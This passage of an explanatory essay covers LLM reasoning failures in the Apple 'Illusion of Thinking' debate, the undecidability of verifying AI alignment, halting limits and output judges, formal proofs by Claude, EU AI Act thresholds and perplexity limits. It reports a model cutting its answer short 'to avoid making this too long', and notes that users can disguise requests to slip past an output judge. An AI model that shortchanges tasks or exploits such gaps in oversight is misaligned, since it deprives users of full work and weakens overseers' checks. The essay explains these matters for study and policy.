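But the result also fits a simpler explanation: the models could already produce the method but made mistakes in carrying it out, so giving it to them didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so they probably could produce it. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the experiment with the less familiar checkers game, and again giving the models the method didn't help. That makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answer, but it leaves open whether they failed to find the method or failed to follow it.

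Raju and Netrapalli later separated the two by shuffling the disks' labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and giving the models a rule that needs no planning: at move n, move the disk that corresponds to the last 1 in n written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third disk moves. Accuracy still fell on long lists of moves, following the curve that their formula predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than the models Apple tested, got further than the other two models before its accuracy fell.

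### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied with a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he credited to the language model Claude Opus. He made three main objections to Apple's experiment.

Lawsen's first objection was about length. At roughly 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Lawsen conceded that most models had already collapsed at eight or nine disks. He suggested that they had cut their answers short without reaching the limit, and cited an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

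Token limits explain at most some of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiments with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no output was cut off. Shojaee and colleagues also noted that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error usually came at around move 40, which looks like a slip rather than an attempt to save space.

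Lawsen was right that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that Apple had marked models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

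The river crossing with three pairs is the best evidence for Apple's conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at about the fourth move. Accumulated slips can hardly explain such an early mistake, since the same model could list a hundred correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a rule, as Lawsen observed, while the river crossing requires the solver to look ahead and reject boatloads that look plausible. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that the models had seen few examples of the river crossing in training. Either way, models from the first half of 2025 failed to plan their way through this puzzle.

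Lawsen's last objection was that Apple should not have tested models by asking them to list every move. He instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for firm numbers.

### Votes and notes

Language models can also produce a reliable list of moves without a program. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Several fresh copies of a language model voted on each move, each given only the information it needed for that move, and the first answer to lead every other by k votes was used. The software discarded badly formatted answers, which tend to contain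 other mistakes. The method worked with relatively small models.

If each copy is right with probability p and all the wrong copies agree with one another, which is the worst case, then

chance that the right move wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million times, and the chance of a perfect solution is about a third. A lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99 per cent. A single copy would have essentially no chance. Voting fails if the most common answer is wrong, because more votes then make that answer more likely to win.

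The trimmed runs in Lima and colleagues' experiment also handled each move as a fresh problem, but they did badly. Voting probably explains the difference, though a move in the Tower of Hanoi may also be easier than a move on a long tape. Meyerson and colleagues compare their method to the error correction in computers, where hardware repairs bits that flip by accident. A laptop's processor can run for billions of steps without a mistake because engineers made it that reliable.

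Storing intermediate results outside the model also helps, even without voting. Qiao and colleagues tested two methods on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In the first, a model received the whole expression and answered in a single reply. In the second, the model chose each operation and calculated its result, while simple software only fetched the two numbers and put the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the second method was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. It was sometimes less accurate on short expressions, because each extra exchange was another chance for error. For GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but answers that were cut off or badly formatted rose from 11 to 90.

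Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the collapse Apple reported is an "agentic gap", caused by the conditions under which the models were tested and not by a limit on their reasoning.

### What mistakes in rote work show

People also make mistakes in long calculations. In 1873 the amateur mathematician William Shanks published 707 decimal places of π, calculated by hand. A new calculation in the 1940s showed that only the first 527 were correct, but nobody concluded from this that Shanks did not understand his formula. Clerks who calculated for a living did important sums twice and compared the results, much as Meyerson and colleagues have their models vote.

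Following a fixed rule for a thousand moves, as Turing's clerk does, calls for care more than insight. A model that loses its place on a tape after 60 moves has failed at this task, but it may still be good at working out which method to use. The systems that proved open theorems in 2026 show that models which produce text token by token can work out methods very well, though nobody has reported how those systems perform on Lima and colleagues' machines.

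Still, the mistakes matter for reasoning, because one wrong step in a long argument can spoil everything that follows. A model that gets 97.7 per cent of its steps right will rarely complete a 100-step argument unless it can notice its errors and go back. On hard puzzles, the models Apple tested often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of their allowance on it. In Lima and colleagues' experiment, the software ended the run at the first mistake, so the results show how often a model makes a mistake but not how often it would have caught one.

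Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models write programs. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly, to show whether they understand. The comparison works for an exam about integration, but writing a correct program for a puzzle also shows understanding, arguably more than listing a thousand moves does, since the program works for any number of disks.

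A better reason for Shojaee and colleagues' rule is that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. A model that prints the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi may only be reproducing it from that data. This is an objection to Lawsen's experiment, and equally to treating a list of moves as evidence of reasoning. A more informative experiment would use a puzzle with no published solution and have each model attempt it once by listing moves and once by writing a program, which the experimenters would run on sizes much larger than any in the prompt. A model that could list the moves for small sizes but could not write the program would probably not have found the general method. If a model wrote a working program but went wrong at move 300 of its list, it would have found the method and made an error only in carrying it out.

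## What universality means for testing and regulating general-purpose AI

Tests show how a language model handled the puzzles it was given. A hospital or regulator also wants to know how the model will handle inputs nobody has tried, and would like a program that can determine whether any given AI system behaves acceptably. By Rice's theorem, no program can do this correctly for every system, since some programs behave acceptably and others don't.

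### A checker for every AI system

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, spelled out how the theorem applies. They assume that people have already agreed on what is acceptable and have written it down as a judge J. This is a program that takes an input i and an output o and returns 1 if o is an acceptable response to i, and 0 if it isn't. An AI system M is *aligned*, in their sense, if

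J(i, M(i)) = 1

for every input i. Now suppose that a verifier V could take the code of any system and always report correctly whether that system is aligned. The trick from the proof about the halting problem works here too. Someone could write a system M′ that runs V on its own code and then does the opposite of what V reports, giving a response that J rejects if V calls it aligned, and only responses that J accepts if V calls it misaligned. V is wrong about M′ whatever it reports, which means that no such verifier can exist.

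So even if everyone agreed about values and could state them exactly, that would not give us a general checker. But M′ is a contrived program that simulates its own checker, which ordinary systems such as customer-service assistants don't do. People can still check particular systems, and some are easy to check. For example, a program that answers every question with "I can't help with that" is aligned under any judge that accepts refusals.

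Undecidability doesn't imply that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave unpredictably, although *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws that conclusion from Gödel's and Turing's theorems. No program can predict, for every input, whether the universal machine U will halt, but we can still prove facts about U that hold for every program it runs. For example, if no rule in U's table writes the symbol X, then U never prints an X. This guarantee is narrow, because U can still print any message in a code that doesn't use X.

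### Systems that have to stop

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems out of parts with proven properties, instead of training a system and inspecting it afterwards. They begin with an ordinary neural network, which always stops because it has finitely many layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, one can try all 2ᴸ inputs and use J to check each output. This works for a 16-bit input, which has 65,536 possible values, but a 300-bit input, or about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

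An easier method is to run J on every output and replace any that J rejects with a fixed, harmless one. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. The network might print 1.7, so engineers add a function that forces every output into the range from 0 to 1. The result is then always a possible probability, though it may be badly wrong. For a chatbot, J would have to recognise harmful text, and Melo and colleagues regard defining it as the main difficulty. Users can also disguise a request so that the system accepts it, and then decode the answer.

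Agents raise a further problem. A single reply from a language model always ends, because the software around the model stops it after a set number of tokens. But an agent puts the model inside a second loop, which may go on forever, and a judge that waits for the final output may never get one. Melo and colleagues therefore require every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. Engineers could enforce this with a counter that stops everything when it runs out. They could also give the system a goal of the form

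value = reward for the state reached − cost of the time used

where the cost keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper's illustration is the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until it causes a flood.

The counter is the better idea because it works whatever the system is trying to do. The growing penalty makes a system stop only if the system pursues the goal its designers chose, and whether a trained system does so is the problem that Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

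They also write that guaranteeing that systems halt makes their other properties decidable, but this isn't true in general. For any program p with its input built in, there is a program T that receives a number n, runs p for n moves, and then prints something forbidden if p has halted and "fine" if it hasn't. T stops on every input. It misbehaves on some input exactly when p halts, so a checker that worked for all systems that always stop would solve the halting problem. The whole run needs a limit fixed in advance, as the counter provides. Such a limit also restricts how much input the system can read, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

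Developers can limit the running time of a single run of a deployed model. But a coding agent writes files that its next run can read, so a series of short runs can carry out one long computation, and the limit would have to cover the whole series. Even for a single run, a context window has far too many possible contents for anyone to check them all. Melo and colleagues accept that checking a system that halts may be possible only in theory, and that a system can halt every time and still be misaligned. A limit on running time is still useful because it restricts how much an agent can do before a person looks at the results.

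### Proofs about particular programs

Programmers often look for crashes by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. A fuzz test that finds nothing shows only that those inputs were harmless. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem replaced such tests with proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

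EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how researchers turned the expected outcome of each of 239 existing fuzz tests into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof-checking program Rocq verified them. There are more than 2^(500,000,000) inputs under 64 MB, so testing could not have covered them all.

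The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

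The proofs don't conflict with Rice's theorem, because Claude needed only a proof for each of these programs, not a method that works for every program. For some other programs, it failed to find a proof.

The guarantee covers compiled programs for RISC-V processors, under a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. It does not cover programs that do several things at once, programs that load other code while they run, or faulty hardware. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about one complete x86 program running under Linux and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

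A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing or causing a memory error, as when a shop's website lets a customer use the same discount code twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs like this, which break the unstated rules for how software should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that AI can write the proofs, the hard part is stating what to prove. They work for a company that sells this kind of help, but the point is sound.

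Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that someone has proved about a piece of software instead of calling it "formally verified". He adds that readers have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. He is more pessimistic about the parts of software closest to users, such as screen layout, because no formula defines a correct layout.

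People can also prove things about universal machines. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. If that part includes loops and numbers of any size, the interpreter is a universal machine. To check the description, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on the new interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known oddities. The proof guarantees that the interpreter does what each program instructs, but not that the program is harmless.

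Language models are hard to verify because a proof needs an exact specification. Unlike "does not crash", "gives a helpful and harmless answer" has no definition that a proof checker could use. But engineers can prove things about the software around a model. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a small program that requires a person to confirm any payment over £100. Engineers can prove that the program enforces this rule for any request the model could send, so the proof holds however badly the model behaves.

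### How much the user has to supply

Since proofs cover so little of what a language model does, people also need a way to measure what it can do. Universality doesn't measure this. Networks with random weights can be universal, and so can a machine with two states and 18 symbols, but a strong language model whose only memory is a summary of earlier text is not universal. A law that applied to universal systems would cover those networks and that machine but not the language model.

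A laptop can do whatever a language model does if somebody installs the right program, so the two differ in how much the user has to supply. Testers should therefore check what a system does with a short request that an ordinary person could write. Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than passing is that it has one. The model might succeed with another prompt or better tools, so testers have to try many ways to elicit the ability, and they may still miss one.

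### What "general-purpose" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products (quoted in Open Future, 2025). Models that developers use only for research before release are exempt.

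The word "competently" separates this definition from universality. A laptop can run any program, but it has no competence at medicine until someone installs medical software, so it is general-purpose in the engineering sense but not the legal one.

Establishing competence across many tasks takes many tests, so the European Commission also uses the number of arithmetic operations in training (floating-point operations, or FLOP), which developers can count.

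| Training | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | The Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring further duties |
| Another company modifies a model, using more than a third of the original number of operations | That company normally takes on a provider's duties for the modified model |

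The last row comes from the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the first figure in about 28 hours and the second in about 116 days.

The first figure is only a guide. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above 10²³ operations may fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it may qualify if it shows enough. Freshfields, another law firm, gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, which the rules exclude however much computation went into it. The firm adds that the Commission's draft had set the figure at 10²². Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the continued lack of a definition for "significant generality".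 This leaves companies near the threshold unsure of their duties. However, any exact definition would need a list of tasks, and developers could then train models to do badly on those tasks.

Counting operations has the opposite weakness. The count is exact, but a fixed figure corresponds to a more capable model every year as training methods improve.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different figure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and he published OpenAI's own results. To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

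perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p))

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. The perplexity is therefore 2², or 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. The average is also the number of bits per token to which the model could compress the text, and Pachocki sees modern AI as mainly the training of better compressors. Unlike universality, perplexity distinguishes a good model from a table of which symbol follows which.

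Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and would not train a model past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and writing working code. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

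Perplexity can fail to reflect large gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, so nearly all of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the perplexity of OpenAI's models has improved quickly again.

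Mowshowitz also notes that scores depend on the choice of text and on how software splits it into tokens. Suppose a model could compress a paragraph to 40 bits. If the software splits the paragraph into 20 tokens, each takes 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. If it uses 10 longer tokens, each takes 4 bits and the perplexity is 16, though the model predicts the paragraph equally well. Testers could avoid the dependence on tokens by counting bits per character, but they would still have to agree on a secret set of texts. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is worth publishing, as do several people at the evaluator METR. One of them considers it a better guide than the amount of computation, because much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

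In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect for a limit on one number, but developers would need other tests too.

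### A chip that runs everything except harmful programs

Limits on training bind only the developers who accept them or whom a government can reach. Chips that run every program except the harmful ones would be a simpler solution, but the writer Cory Doctorow argued in a 2011 talk that nobody knows how to build them.

A processor adds, compares and copies in the same way whether a program designs medicines or poisons. If a chip had a list of forbidden programs, a programmer could get around it by adding a useless instruction to a forbidden program, translating it into another language, or encrypting it and having a second program decrypt it as it runs. Every version computes the same thing, so to catch them all, the chip would have to recognise programs by what they compute, which Rice's theorem proves is impossible in general. Harm also depends on the user. A program that searches software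 for security holes can help people repair the software or break into it.

In 2021 the chip maker Nvidia tried to restrict one use of its graphics cards. Gamers couldn't get the cards because so many people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia sold a card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected signs of Ethereum mining. Within weeks the company had accidentally released a driver without the limit, and by 2022 programmers had written mining software that got around it.

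Most rules therefore regulate who has access to a system, its scale, or what people do with it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Compute thresholds regulate scale, as did the American export rules of 2022, which restricted the sale to China of chips that both computed and exchanged data with one another quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the original chip's 600. It could run the same programs but was less suited to training very large models across thousands of chips. Fraud laws regulate use, and apply whichever program the fraudster ran.

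An iPhone or a games console contains a universal processor, yet it normally runs only programs that its manufacturer has approved. The manufacturer signs each approved program with a secret number, called a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes one character of the program, the check fails. This limits what most owners can run, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it because the device checks only who approved a program, not what the program does. The manufacturer's reviewers have to judge what it does, but they can reject any program they don't understand, whereas a perfect checker would have to be right about every program.

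The limit lasts only as long as the key stays secret and the device has no exploitable bugs. In 2010 hackers worked out how to calculate Sony's private key for the PlayStation 3, because Sony had used the same supposedly random number in every signature. An approved program may also run unapproved ones, as a web browser does when it runs code from the pages it opens. Manufacturers can forbid or confine interpreters, as Apple does, but the owner then has a less general computer.

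Engineers could build data-centre chips that load only signed AI models, which would stop people from running a stolen or unapproved model on those chips. But users choose a language model's task by typing a prompt, much as they choose an interpreter's task by giving it a program, so the people who sign a model can't review every task in advance.
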